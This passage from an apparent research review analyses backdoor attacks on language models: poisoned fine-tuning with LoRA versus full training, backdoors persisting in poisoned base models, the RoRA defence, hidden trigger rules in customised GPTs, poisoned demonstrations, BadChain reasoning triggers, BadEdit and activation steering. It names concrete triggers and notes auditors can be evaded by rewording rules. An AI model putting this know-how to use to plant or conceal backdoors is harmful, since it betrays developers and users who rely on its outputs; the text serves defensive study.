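This explains why LoRA might learn a backdoor slowly, but it doesn't prove that it does. The matrix A compresses the signs of sentiment as much as the trigger, so it should hinder the clean task too. Negative semi-definiteness guarantees a smaller kernel only for a text paired with itself. For two different texts, the extra term can have either sign. The relation also leaves out LoRA's scaling factor α/r. With the α of 16 and rank of 8 in the experiments, that factor would multiply LoRA's part by four and raise the eight eigenvalues from −2/3 to +1/3. The other 1,016 would stay at −1, so the argument depends on the directions that A discards.

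The theory also assumes extremely wide layers whose kernel stays constant during training. In practice, A changes. Liang and colleagues suggest this may be why the variance of A's starting values had almost no effect on one of the two kinds of attack they tested, contrary to their prediction.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same poisoned data

They trained BERT-large on six two-label tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, and repeated every run five times. The tasks include sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). To plant the backdoor, they appended a short string of punctuation to some training texts and changed those texts' labels to 1. They then added the string to the test texts and measured how well the model still classified them.

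LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on the triggered texts. The gains were largest on tasks such as SST-2 and QQP, while the two methods were about equal on CoLA. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed consistently under both methods. Liang and colleagues also varied the rank from 4 to 512, and resistance to the backdoor fell as the rank rose. Lelle's adapters showed the same trend, as did those in *Poison with Style* (2026), which tested ranks 4 to 32 on a model that writes code.

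The result was the opposite when Liang and colleagues flipped the labels of random training examples without adding a trigger. LoRA then lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, slightly on SST-2 and clearly on QQP, and the gap widened as the share of flipped labels grew. Low ranks did worst. They attribute the reversal to the two attacks' different aims. A backdoor has to affect triggered texts while leaving clean ones alone, so it needs its own directions in the update. Random mislabelling does most damage when the wrong examples act on the same directions as the correct ones, and a low-rank update has few other directions.

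The learning rates make this second result harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues tuned each method for stable and competitive results, so they trained low-rank LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00003, but full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA at 0.000003. A tenfold higher learning rate might make LoRA fit more of the wrong labels, whatever its rank. The higher rate is a less likely explanation for the backdoor result, since it usually helps a backdoor, as it did in Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiments. But the same learning rate affects A and B differently from a full matrix, so no choice of rates would make the comparison completely fair.

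The length of training may matter more. Each run used at most 80,000 examples (10,000 steps of eight). That is little more than one pass over SST-2 and less than a quarter of a pass over QQP, which has about 364,000 question pairs. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, most of the backdoor formed only after the second pass. The large gaps on SST-2 and QQP could therefore arise because LoRA learns a backdoor later than full fine-tuning, and they might shrink if training continued.

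Liang and colleagues also test four other attacks. They report accuracy, precision and recall on the triggered texts, but not the ASR. Together, the three figures imply a share of positive examples that matches SST-2. The last two columns of the table give the approximate ASR calculated from that share and the reported figures.

| Attack | Accuracy, full (%) | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Implied ASR, full (%) | Implied ASR, LoRA (%) |
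|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several triggers together | 82.9 | 89.1 | 33 | 19 |
| Style | 75.3 | 85.5 | 49 | 27 |
| Correct labels only | 91.8 | 92.4 | 12 | 11 |
| Instruction | 51.4 | 53.1 | 99 | 95 |

LoRA does better in every row, but it helps substantially only where the attack partly worked. The clean-label attack barely worked on either model, since a clean classifier with about 93% accuracy would also mislabel several per cent of the negative texts. The instruction attack succeeded almost completely on both.

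The gaps are also small for generated text. In an appendix, Liang and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on instruction data, 2% of it poisoned (about 1,000 examples if they used the whole dataset), so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. The ASR was 90.9% with full fine-tuning and 84.8% with LoRA for the first attack, 92.9% and 88.9% for the second, and 86.9% and 84.8% for the third. All six figures are multiples of 1/99, so the differences are probably six, four and two prompts out of 99. The ASR was lower with LoRA each time, but still too high for LoRA to count as protection.

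### Clean training on a poisoned base

When the poison is already in the base model, LoRA's slowness helps the attacker. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) poisoned models by full fine-tuning and then trained them on clean data, as a victim would. They used 800 to 1,500 poisoned examples, all with correct labels, and every attack had an ASR above 95% before the clean training.

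In the harder of the two scenarios, the attacker doesn't have the victim's data and trains on a similar dataset. The attacker replaced SST-2 with longer film reviews from IMDb, CR (customer reviews) with another set of film reviews, and CoLA with SST-2. The triggers were the rare word "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" and an unusual syntax. The table gives the ASR in per cent after the victim's clean training, listing the results for full fine-tuning first and rank-8 LoRA second.

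| Dataset and trigger | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 77.6 / 99.7 | 13.8 / 99.7 | 33.7 / 100 |
| SST-2, sentence | 68.2 / 100 | 9.4 / 87.1 | 14.2 / 100 |
| SST-2, syntax | 67.9 / 79.3 | 58.5 / 71.1 | 47.2 / 70.9 |
| CR, rare word | 43.2 / 92.6 | 46.1 / 99.9 | 99.6 / 100 |
| CR, sentence | 27.7 / 84.2 | 20.3 / 98.8 | 90.2 / 100 |
| CR, syntax | 88.9 / 97.2 | 83.0 / 94.1 | 90.9 / 97.3 |
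| CoLA, rare word | 99.6 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CoLA, sentence | 100 / 100 | 98.3 / 99.8 | 100 / 100 |
| CoLA, syntax | 24.0 / 16.5 | 30.2 / 35.4 | 60.9 / 74.8 |

LoRA leaves a higher attack success rate (ASR) than full fine-tuning in 23 of the 27 comparisons, the same ASR in three and a lower one in one. The difference is often very large on SST-2. For example, LoRA leaves the sentence backdoor in LLaMA fully working, while full fine-tuning cuts its ASR to 14.2%. Clean accuracy on SST-2 does not reveal this difference, because it is about the same with either method and slightly higher with LoRA in LLaMA.

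Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, though. It barely affects the rare-word and sentence triggers on CoLA, or the same triggers in LLaMA on CR. It also works less well when the attacker has the victim's own dataset. If the attacker poisons LLaMA with SST-2 instead of IMDb, the sentence trigger still has an ASR of 99.7% after full fine-tuning on SST-2.

The CoLA figures may partly measure something other than a backdoor. The target label is 0, which in CoLA means "unacceptable", and inserting "mn" or an unrelated remark into a grammatical sentence arguably makes it unacceptable. A clean model might also reject many of these texts, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how a clean model classifies them.

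Other forms of PEFT also preserve backdoors. For RoBERTa on SST-2, the average ASR over the three triggers was 90.4% after P-tuning v1 but 58.8% after P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to those extra parameters. On this view, a model forgets more of a backdoor when fine-tuning can change more of the model.

Zhao and colleagues also used the persistence of backdoors to detect poisoned inputs. They trained a second copy of the poisoned model with PEFT on clean texts with random labels. This copy can't learn the task, so for an ordinary review it is about 50% confident in either label. But it often still links the trigger to the target label, which makes it far more confident when the trigger appears. In the main experiments they treated an input as poisoned if this confidence exceeded 0.7. For RoBERTa on SST-2, this reduced the rare-word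 ASR after LoRA from 99.7% to zero, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. For LLaMA on CR, the syntax attack still succeeded 59.5% of the time.

### How strong an update has to be

Clean LoRA training leaves the poisoned weights W_pre unchanged, so the low-rank update has to outweigh the backdoor. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) ask how strong the update must be to do so. They argue that its low rank isn't the main obstacle, although too little capacity to overwrite the backdoor would be a natural explanation.

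Their model is a single linear layer that produces one score per label. Let x be a clean text and x* the same text with the trigger, both scaled to length 1. With an update ΔW = BA and a scale s = α/r, the correct label leads the target label on the triggered text by

$$M_s(x^*) = c\cdot W_{\text{pre}}\,x^* + s\,c\cdot\Delta W\,x^*$$

where the vector c subtracts the target label's score from the correct label's. The backdoor makes the first term negative, and the model forgets the backdoor on this text once the second term is large enough to make the sum positive.

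The size of each term depends on the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most by which it can stretch any input. Call these values σ_pre for the frozen weights and σ_Δ for the update. Three fractions between 0 and 1 then describe how much of that strength bears on the choice between the two labels:

- ρ_bd limits the backdoor's pull towards the target label, which is at most ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre.
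- ρ_cl measures the update's support for the correct label on the clean text, which is at least ρ_cl‖c‖σ_Δ.
- ρ_tr limits how far the trigger can change that support, which is at most ρ_tr‖c‖σ_Δ.

On the triggered text, the update therefore supports the correct label by at least (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)‖c‖σ_Δ. Writing ρ_eff for ρ_cl − ρ_tr gives

$$M_s(x^*) \ge \|c\|\left(-\rho_{\text{bd}}\,\sigma_{\text{pre}} + s\,\rho_{\text{eff}}\,\sigma_\Delta\right)$$

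If ρ_eff is positive, the right-hand side is positive for every scale above

$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

(As printed, the assumption about ρ_bd says that the backdoor's pull is at least this strong, but the proof needs it to be at most this strong. With the inequality reversed, the derivation works.)

As an invented example, suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25 and the frozen matrix is ten times as strong as the update. Then s* = (0.5 / 0.25) × 10 = 20. Luong and Chen's LoRA settings give a scale of 16/8 = 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 16/16 = 1 for LLaMA, so the update would have to be at least ten times larger to guarantee forgetting. If the update were twice as strong and twice as well aligned, the threshold would fall to 5. The threshold only marks where forgetting is guaranteed, so a particular model may forget its backdoor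 at a smaller scale.

The rank r appears in the formula only through s, although it could also influence σ_Δ and the three fractions. In BERT and RoBERTa, Luong and Chen found that the largest singular values of the updates were far below those of the frozen weights in every layer. The updates also overlapped slightly with the leading directions of the frozen weights, which may include directions that respond to the trigger. When they scaled up a finished LoRA update in a poisoned LLaMA, the ASR stayed near its maximum over small and moderate scales and then fell sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. At a scale of 128, clean accuracy also fell.

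They suggest that the updates are weak because the poisoned base already performs the task well. BERT poisoned with film reviews classifies 86% of customer reviews correctly before the victim trains it, which leaves little for the adapter to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because an adapter can learn a great deal and still leave the backdoor intact. LLaMA poisoned with IMDb reviews scores only 51% on SST-2, about the level of guessing. LoRA training raises that to 95.9%, but the rare-word ASR is still 100%.

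Some variants of LoRA also train low-rank updates but initialize or structure them differently, and their results are better evidence against a purely rank-based explanation. For BERT on SST-2 with the rare-word trigger, the ASR was 99.7% after ordinary LoRA but 56.1% after DoRA, 42.6% after PiSSA and 35.1% after OLoRA. With the sentence trigger, however, all three variants stayed at 99.9% or 100%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), which studies ordinary knowledge rather than backdoors, also found that LoRA's forgetting depends on more than its rank. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after one task but more after several tasks in a row.

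### Stronger updates with RoRA

Luong and Chen's repair, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), changes LoRA training in three ways, each aimed at one part of the threshold. During training, it randomly drops 10% of the frozen weights' contribution so that the update has to do more of the clean task and ρ_cl rises. It also penalizes overlap between the update and the main directions of the frozen weights, to lower ρ_tr. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen matrix.

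In practice, the overlap penalty has to be soft, because if a square frozen matrix has full rank, only a zero update has no overlap with it.

These are the results after clean training with RoRA. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and trigger | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare word | 7.5 / 92.5 | 6.5 / 96.0 | 2.3 / 93.7 |
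| SST-2, sentence | 10.5 / 91.7 | 17.1 / 95.8 | 11.9 / 94.3 |
| CR, rare word | 2.7 / 88.7 | 7.3 / 93.8 | 4.4 / 92.8 |
| CR, sentence | 1.5 / 89.3 | 4.8 / 92.9 | 10.2 / 92.1 |
| CoLA, rare word | 4.9 / 83.3 | 5.7 / 82.3 | 30.2 / 82.3 |

On SST-2 and CR, ASR was mostly above 90% with LoRA, and RoRA lowers it to between 1.5% and 17.1%. For LLaMA on SST-2, clean accuracy is about two points lower than with LoRA, and for the other models it changes by at most about one and a half points. RoRA usually removes more of the backdoor than full fine-tuning. An exception is RoBERTa on SST-2 with the sentence trigger, where full fine-tuning left an ASR of 9.4%.

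RoRA is least effective on CoLA, where the ASR with the sentence trigger remained at 60.1% in BERT and 74.9% in RoBERTa. The rare-word ASR was much lower. After RoRA, a BERT model with good clean accuracy ignores "mn" almost completely, so most of the original rare-word ASR in BERT probably came from a real backdoor rather than from "mn" making sentences unacceptable. It remains unclear how much of the sentence-trigger ASR comes from a backdoor and how much from the inserted sentence making the text unacceptable.

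The comparison favours RoRA to an unknown extent, because Luong and Chen copied the LoRA and full fine-tuning results from Zhao and colleagues but reported the best of several of their own runs for RoRA. RoRA's results also depend on its settings. When Luong and Chen dropped 5% of the frozen weights' contribution in LLaMA instead of 10%, the rare-word ASR on SST-2 was 54.1%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they couldn't use it to tell which setting had worked.

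Luong and Chen also tested parts of the method separately on SST-2. Dropping part of the frozen weights' contribution lowered the ASR most. On its own, it cut the ASR for LLaMA to 23.0% with the rare word and 12.8% with the sentence, while the overlap penalty alone left 77.5% and 98.4%. Choosing a larger scale before training doesn't replace these measures. For RoBERTa with RoRA, raising α to 128, which makes the scale 16, increased the ASR to 69.2%. The threshold applies to enlarging a finished update, whereas a different α also changes what the update learns.

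### Slow to learn and slow to forget

Liang and colleagues found LoRA more resistant to backdoors, while Zhao and colleagues found it more vulnerable. Both used BERT-large, SST-2 and rank 8, so neither the model nor the rank explains the disagreement. The difference is that Liang's adapters had to learn the backdoor from the training data, while Zhao's had to counteract one already in the base model.

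According to the kernel formula, one training step on an example x changes the output on a triggered text x′ in proportion to K(x, x′). If x is poisoned, the step strengthens the backdoor, and if x is clean, the step may weaken it. LoRA discards most directions of the input, so its kernel is much smaller on average. At the same learning rate, it therefore both learns and forgets a backdoor more slowly.

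Low-rank training slows both the planting and the forgetting of a backdoor, but the effect on forgetting lasts longer. Poisoned examples contain the trigger, so every pass over them directly trains the association between the trigger and the target label, and more passes, more examples or a higher rank can make up for the slow start. Clean examples lack the trigger, so they affect the backdoor only indirectly, and they never change the weights that hold it as long as the base stays frozen. If the developer later unloads the adapter, the poisoned base remains unchanged.

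A low rank may therefore give some protection against a weak attack to a developer who trusts the base model but not the training data. Ordinary LoRA is usually the worse choice for a developer who trusts the data but not the base model. RoRA might reverse that, but Luong and Chen tested it only on clean training data. An update strong enough to outweigh an old backdoor might also learn a new one faster if the developer's data contained poisoned examples.

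## Attacks that need no fine-tuning

An attack without fine-tuning links the trigger to the target label in text that the model reads before it answers. A prompt for classification consists of instructions I, usually some worked examples D, and the text x. The model returns the label

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y P(y \mid I, D, x; \theta)$$

The attacker changes I or D instead of the weights θ.

Developers train their models to follow instructions, including conditional ones. A shop might ask its review sorter to label every review that mentions a refund "urgent". A rule that links the trigger "cf" to the label "positive" has the same form, and the model can obey it without further training. Models also work out tasks from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), so an attacker can supply examples that fit the rule instead of stating it. In both cases, the model's attention layers relate the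 text being classified to the instructions or examples earlier in the prompt, so the trigger can change the answer even though no weight encodes its link to the label.

### A rule in the instructions

*Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied customised models such as OpenAI's GPTs, which people build by writing instructions for ChatGPT and can share with others. The attacker publishes a useful classifier of this kind with the backdoor rule in its instructions, which users cannot read. The attacker needs no access to the underlying model or its training data.

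The researchers tried three kinds of trigger: the word "cf", a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and a topic. Each prompt also contained four clean examples. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the word trigger on four of the six models. Ranges cover the results for different target labels.

| Dataset (labels) | LLaMA 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
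| SST-2 (2) | 94.2–96.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.6–99.8 |
| SMS spam (2) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AG News (4) | 96.7–99.8 | 82.3–95.1 | 100 | 97.8–99.8 |
| Amazon products (6) | 56.0–72.4 | 29.3–48.6 | 96.6–99.5 | 99.6–100 |
| DBPedia (14) | 57.4–89.1 | 84.2–90.1 | 99.9–100 | 98.4–99.9 |

Stronger models are easier to attack, which makes sense if the attack depends on the model following instructions. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that a developer could hardly train this weakness away without making the model perform worse.

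The reported baseline for the ASR is random guessing (16.7% for six labels), not a clean model's score. This hardly matters for GPT-4, but the backdoor may account for very little of Mixtral's 29.3% on Amazon.

They also say that the rule has a negligible effect on clean accuracy. That is roughly true of GPT-4, which lost at most 3.3 percentage points with the word trigger. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell much more, from 94.3% to 83.5% on SMS spam when the target label was "spam", and from 84.3% to 75.4% on Amazon when the target was pet supplies. Perhaps the model sometimes applied the rule to texts without the trigger.

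The syntactic trigger worked slightly less well on GPT-4, with an ASR of 95.1% to 98.4% on SST-2 and 85.1% to 91.9% on DBPedia. For the topic trigger, the task was always sentiment classification, and the prompt asked the model to name the topic before the sentiment, so the backdoor depends on the model's ability to recognise the topic. GPT-4's ASR was 96.0% to 96.5% when the trigger was any spam message, but only 58.5% to 69.0%, not far above guessing, when it was any legitimate message. With the legitimate-message trigger, clean accuracy also dropped from 94.0% to as low as 78.5%.

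How well a stated rule works can also depend on its position and the length of the prompt. On the Amazon data, GPT-4 followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it came before the examples and 59.5% when it came after them. In a 1,084-word prompt for SST-2, the rule still worked almost every time on GPT-4 and Claude 3, but the ASR on LLaMA 2 fell to 48.3%, no better than guessing. A fine-tuned backdoor doesn't depend on where a sentence appears in the prompt, though it may have other weaknesses.

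### Examples that pair the trigger with a label

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested whether examples in the prompt could mislead a model. Zhao and colleagues describe its three settings, each with 16 demonstrations:

- The researchers chose the demonstrations at random, inserted the trigger into eight and changed the labels of those eight to the target label.
- They took all 16 from one class and again gave eight the trigger and the target label.
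- They chose 16 at random and gave all of them the trigger and the target label.

With random demonstrations, some clean examples may also carry the target label, so that label appears both with and without the trigger. If all 16 demonstrations come from a single class other than the target, only the triggered ones have the target label, and the trigger is the clearest difference between the two groups. If all 16 contain the trigger, there are no clean examples for contrast, and a model that always gives the target label fits them perfectly. Zhang and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall sharply when they poisoned all eight demonstrations in a prompt.

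*DecodingTrust* also puts a written rule in the instructions, so an attack that succeeded with that rule present might not have worked with the demonstrations alone.

ICLAttack (2024), which shares several authors with the survey, relies on demonstrations in the prompt rather than a malicious instruction. In one version, the attacker adds a sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" to some demonstrations and leaves all the labels correct. The same sentence in the text to be classified later activates the backdoor. In the other, the attacker changes the wording of the prompt around some demonstrations, so the text to be classified needs no trigger. As with ProAttack, only someone who controls the prompt can activate the backdoor in this second version.

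In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) re-ran these attacks on the same models and datasets, which makes the attacks easier to compare. The table gives the ASR in per cent, first for Llama 2 7B and then for the 13B version. The last row gives each label's share if all labels were equally common. BadChain, which poisons reasoning steps, comes up below.

| Attack | SST-2 | SMS spam | AG News | DBPedia |
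|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97.6 / 99.9 | 50.4 / 86.6 |
| *DecodingTrust* | 92.3 / 93.0 | 74.5 / 54.3 | 27.1 / 22.0 | 10.4 / 10.8 |
| ICLAttack | 43.5 / 51.8 | 74.0 / 49.0 | 22.5 / 19.8 | 10.6 / 8.9 |
| BadChain | 69.8 / 62.3 | 52.5 / 29.3 | 32.4 / 22.8 | 18.9 / 11.0 |
| Equal share | 50 | 50 | 25 | 7.1 |

ICLAttack probably had little or no effect in this comparison. Its scores mostly follow the number of labels, and an accurate model that ignored the trigger would score about the same if the test included texts that already belonged to the target class. The one high score was 74.0% on SMS spam, but that model's clean accuracy with the same prompt was only 56.75%. A general bias towards one label could explain both numbers.

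Zhang and colleagues got a similar result when they poisoned two of four demonstrations on SST-2 and left out the written rule, with an ASR between 39.5% and 53.0% across six models. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, describe attacks through poisoned demonstrations as effective. The re-runs may have used too few poisoned examples, since they used two and *DecodingTrust* used eight or 16. Correct labels probably also weaken ICLAttack, as they do clean-label attacks on training data.

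The *DecodingTrust* attack clearly worked on SST-2, but on AG News and DBPedia it did little better than ICLAttack. Stating a rule was the only method that worked on all four datasets. But on AG News, Llama 2 7B had a clean accuracy of only 79.0% with the rule, compared with about 91% with the *DecodingTrust* prompt.

Zhang and colleagues found that combining a rule with examples that illustrate it could weaken the attack. They kept the word-trigger rule in a prompt with eight demonstrations and poisoned two of them. On the Amazon data, the ASR fell from 97.1% to 27.9% for Mistral 7B and from 99.2% to 47.8% for GPT-3.5, although they had expected it to rise. The result may be specific to their prompt format, but it suggests that demonstrations are not a reliable substitute for, or addition to, an instruction.

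### Reasoning steps that carry the trigger

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model worked examples that include the reasoning as well as the answer. BadChain (2024) adds a false step to some of these examples. In one example given by Zhao and colleagues, the question asks how many sweets a boy gave away if he started with 21 and has 10 left, and it ends with the trigger phrase "In arcane parlance". The reasoning correctly reaches 11, then multiplies it by 2.1 to give 23.1. A later question with the same phrase should lead the model to add the same step.

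The attacker has to control the worked examples and get the trigger into the question, but doesn't need access to the weights or training data. The attack usually aims to cause a wrong calculation, so getting the model to output a fixed class label is an awkward test of it. Its weak results on AG News and DBPedia are little evidence of how well it works on reasoning.

For reasoning attacks, Liu and colleagues measured how often the response included the false step and how often it ended with the attacker's answer. The table shows their results for GPT-4o as percentages. GSM8K and ASDiv contain school mathematics problems, MATH contains harder ones, and StrategyQA contains questions that require several facts to answer.

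| Dataset | False step | Attacker's answer | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, BadChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.2 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 4.6 |
| ASDiv | 88.0 | 82.8 | 87.6 | 81.8 |
| MATH | 30.8 | 20.3 | 66.5 | 56.2 |
| StrategyQA | 100 | 80.8 | 83.0 | 82.5 |

As the last column shows, GPT-4o got nearly every GSM8K question wrong with or without the trigger, so the attack was less successful than it looks. Liu and colleagues explain that all the worked examples on this dataset were poisoned, so the model presumably took the false step to be part of the method. Anyone who tested it on ordinary questions would notice that it was broken. The results on ASDiv and StrategyQA fit the definition of a backdoor much better.

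*ELBA-Bench* calls BadChain universally dominant on reasoning tasks, which is too strong because the attack's success rate on MATH was 30.8%. The paper also claims that better reasoners are more vulnerable. This has some support, but part of the pattern comes from how success is measured. To reach the attacker's answer, a model has to solve the problem and then carry out the false step correctly, so a weaker model can miss that answer through its own errors even when it includes the false step. On GSM8K, Vicuna 13B, a small open model, included the false step in 66.4% of its responses but reached the attacker's answer in only 9.9%.

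### Tests on newer models

*ELBA-Bench* (2025) tested only models from 2024 or earlier. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) re-ran the word-trigger rule and BadChain on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 between December 2025 and March 2026.

One of the tasks is a form of classification in which the model reads a piece of code and either names the type of security flaw in it or answers "safe", which is also the target label. Stating the rule in the instructions gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97.2% across the four models, while BadChain succeeded a little over half the time. With clean instructions, the trigger produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time on any task, so almost all of the 97.2% comes from the rule.

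The set contained only 47 pieces of code, and even with clean instructions the models identified the flaw correctly in just 46.3% of cases on average. The ASR therefore measures how readily a model outputs "safe" when the rule requires it, often for code that it would have misjudged anyway. Still, two years of progress evidently did not stop models from following a rule like this one. The word-trigger rule also worked 94.5% of the time when the task was to write code comments and the planted behaviour was to insert a link to a fake website.

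No comparable re-run supports ICLAttack or the *DecodingTrust* settings on models of 2026. For those, the most recent evidence is *ELBA-Bench*, where ICLAttack was weak on classification. On a question-answering test, its ASR was 12% to 15% on GPT-4 but 60% to 70% on Vicuna 7B, so it doesn't share the stated rule's tendency to work better on stronger models. (Liu and colleagues print identical figures for Vicuna 13B and 33B in all 12 question-answering results, which looks like a copying error, so a trend with size within that family is impossible to judge.)

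### Editing weights and steering activations

Attacks that need no fine-tuning can still require a great deal of access, as two of these do.

BadEdit (2024) plants a backdoor by model editing, a technique for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. Editing methods commonly treat a weight matrix W as a memory that maps an input k to an output v. To change one association, the editor looks for a small change Δ that makes the following sum small:

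$$\|(W+\Delta)k_* - v_*\|^2 + \|\Delta K\|^2$$

Here k_* is the input that W receives when the trigger is present, v_* is an output that leads to the target label, and the columns of K are inputs from ordinary text. The first term links the trigger to the target label, and the second preserves behaviour on everything else. The two-part training loss serves the same two purposes, but here the editor can solve for Δ with linear algebra instead of making many passes over a dataset.

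According to Zhao and colleagues, BadEdit needs few poisoned examples and little computing power, but the attacker needs prior knowledge. The attacker also needs the model's weights and a victim who will use the edited copy. Weight poisoning by fine-tuning shares these requirements.

Activation steering changes neither the weights nor the prompt. Wang and Shu (2023), in the attack they named TA2, compared a model's internal activations for its normal output with those for the output of a model without safety training. The difference gives a steering vector v. While the model runs, the attacker adds the vector to the activations h of a chosen layer:

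$$h' = h + c\,v$$

The constant c sets the vector's strength. The attacker compares several layers to find the one where the vector has the most effect. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service can't do this. A dishonest hosting company could, although it could also replace the answers outright.

It is also doubtful that steering belongs with these attacks because, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, the vector pushes the model's responses in one direction and no trigger controls when this happens. To make it a backdoor in the strict sense, the attacker would have to add a program that detects the trigger and switches the vector on.

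The five methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the attacker must control | Where the association sits |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | The application's instructions | Prompt |
| Poisoned demonstrations | The examples in the prompt | Prompt |
| BadChain | The worked reasoning in the prompt | Prompt |
| BadEdit | The weights, and a way to distribute them | Weights |
| Activation steering | The program that runs the model | Added vectors and any switch for them |

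### What the attacker saves and what it costs

An attacker who works through the prompt can target a new task by writing a new sentence. That sentence may keep working when the application switches to a better model. A poisoned adapter would not work with the new model, because its matrices fit only one base model.

These attacks add text to every query. This matters little for a written rule, but the number of demonstrations tends to grow with the number of labels. Reviews in Zhang and colleagues' Amazon set average 91.9 words, so 16 demonstrations of that length would add about 1,470 words to each query. For DBPedia, one demonstration per label adds nearly 800 words. Zhang and colleagues therefore favor a written rule for tasks with many labels.

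The association also disappears as soon as the application's owner deletes the rule, and there is nothing to retrain.

The rule is also readable, so whoever runs the platform can search the prompt for it, which is much easier than searching several billion weights. Zhang and colleagues inserted a rule into 198 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store and asked language models whether any sentence tried to manipulate the output under certain conditions. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both found every poisoned prompt, but GPT-4 wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean ones and GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 5.8%. Even the lower rate would mean about 174,000 false alarms among three million GPTs. GPT-4 did worse when it judged the purpose of each prompt as a whole, catching only 84.8% of the poisoned prompts and wrongly flagging 25.3% of the clean ones.

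By 2026 the check had improved, at least on a small test. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to audit prompts containing each of Zhang's three kinds of rule, and it flagged all of them in all five runs. It missed BadChain in one run out of five. It raised no false alarms, but the test included so few clean prompts that this is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate on three million real ones. An attacker can also reword a rule until this kind of auditor misses it.

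Users of a customised model are in a weaker position than the platform because they can't see the model's instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence in which the user adds a request to ignore any special instruction. It helped in most cases, but on GPT-3.5 with the word trigger it lowered the attack success rate only from 99.8% to 98.5%.

### A backdoor or a prompt injection?

Zhang and colleagues call their attack a backdoor because it has the same two goals as the attacks that use training. They distinguish it from attacks that hijack a prompt by inserting a phrase into the input. For a buyer who integrates the customised model into a shop's software, the attack is comparable to a poisoned model, because the classifier passes ordinary tests but misclassifies inputs that contain "cf", and the buyer can't see why.

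The argument against calling this attack a backdoor is that nothing in the weights links "cf" to "positive". The model is following an instruction, as its developer intended it to. On this view, the malicious part is the text, as in a prompt injection, and the remedy is to control which text the model treats as instructions. The word "backdoor" could lead a defender to look for damage in the weights, where there is none.

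"Prompt injection" doesn't quite fit Zhang's scenario either. In an injection, someone slips instructions past the person who wrote the application, but here the attacker wrote the application and was entitled to give the model instructions. The closest comparison may be a dishonest programmer who takes ordinary software and adds a line that makes it return "positive" whenever the input contains "cf". "Injection" is the better word if an outsider slips the same rule into someone else's system prompt or into a document that the system retrieves, even though the model behaves the same way.

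Poisoned demonstrations are harder to categorize. They contain no instructions that a filter could catch, and the model has to infer the association from examples, much as it would in training.

Both names can be right if they refer to different things. The customised model that the buyer receives has a backdoor, since its behaviour depends on a hidden trigger, but the base model does not. A defender who has access to both can look for the source of the problem by running the triggered text through the base model with clean instructions. If the wrong label persists, and a clean model of the same kind labels the text correctly, the weights are suspect. If the wrong label disappears, the fault is in the prompt or the software around the model.

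## Why adapters are the usual route, and how strong the evidence is

In *Paladin*, a paper about catching phishing emails, Pang and colleagues write that PEFT is the most widely adopted way to plant a backdoor in a large language model, because of the trade-off between an attack's efficiency and its impact. The claim appears in a short review of related work, without a count or a source. It could mean that researchers use PEFT in most of the attacks they publish, or that most people who attack real systems use it. Adapters have clear advantages for both groups, but those advantages don't show how often either group uses them.

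### What makes an adapter attractive

An adapter needs much less memory to train than a full model. Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, assume an attacker who owns a gaming graphics card, and they trained poisoned adapters for a 33-billion-parameter model on a single one. They estimate that fully fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model takes eight data-centre cards a few hours and costs hundreds of dollars. An adapter therefore saves money, but a few hundred dollars would hardly stop a criminal who expected to profit from the attack. The saving also makes no difference to an attacker who only supplies poisoned data.

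Adapters are also small. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a size of about 10 MB for a Llama 2 7B adapter, compared with 14 GB for the model itself. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is about five million parameters, which is modest for an adapter. A rank-16 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer would take about 80 MB, which is still quick to download.

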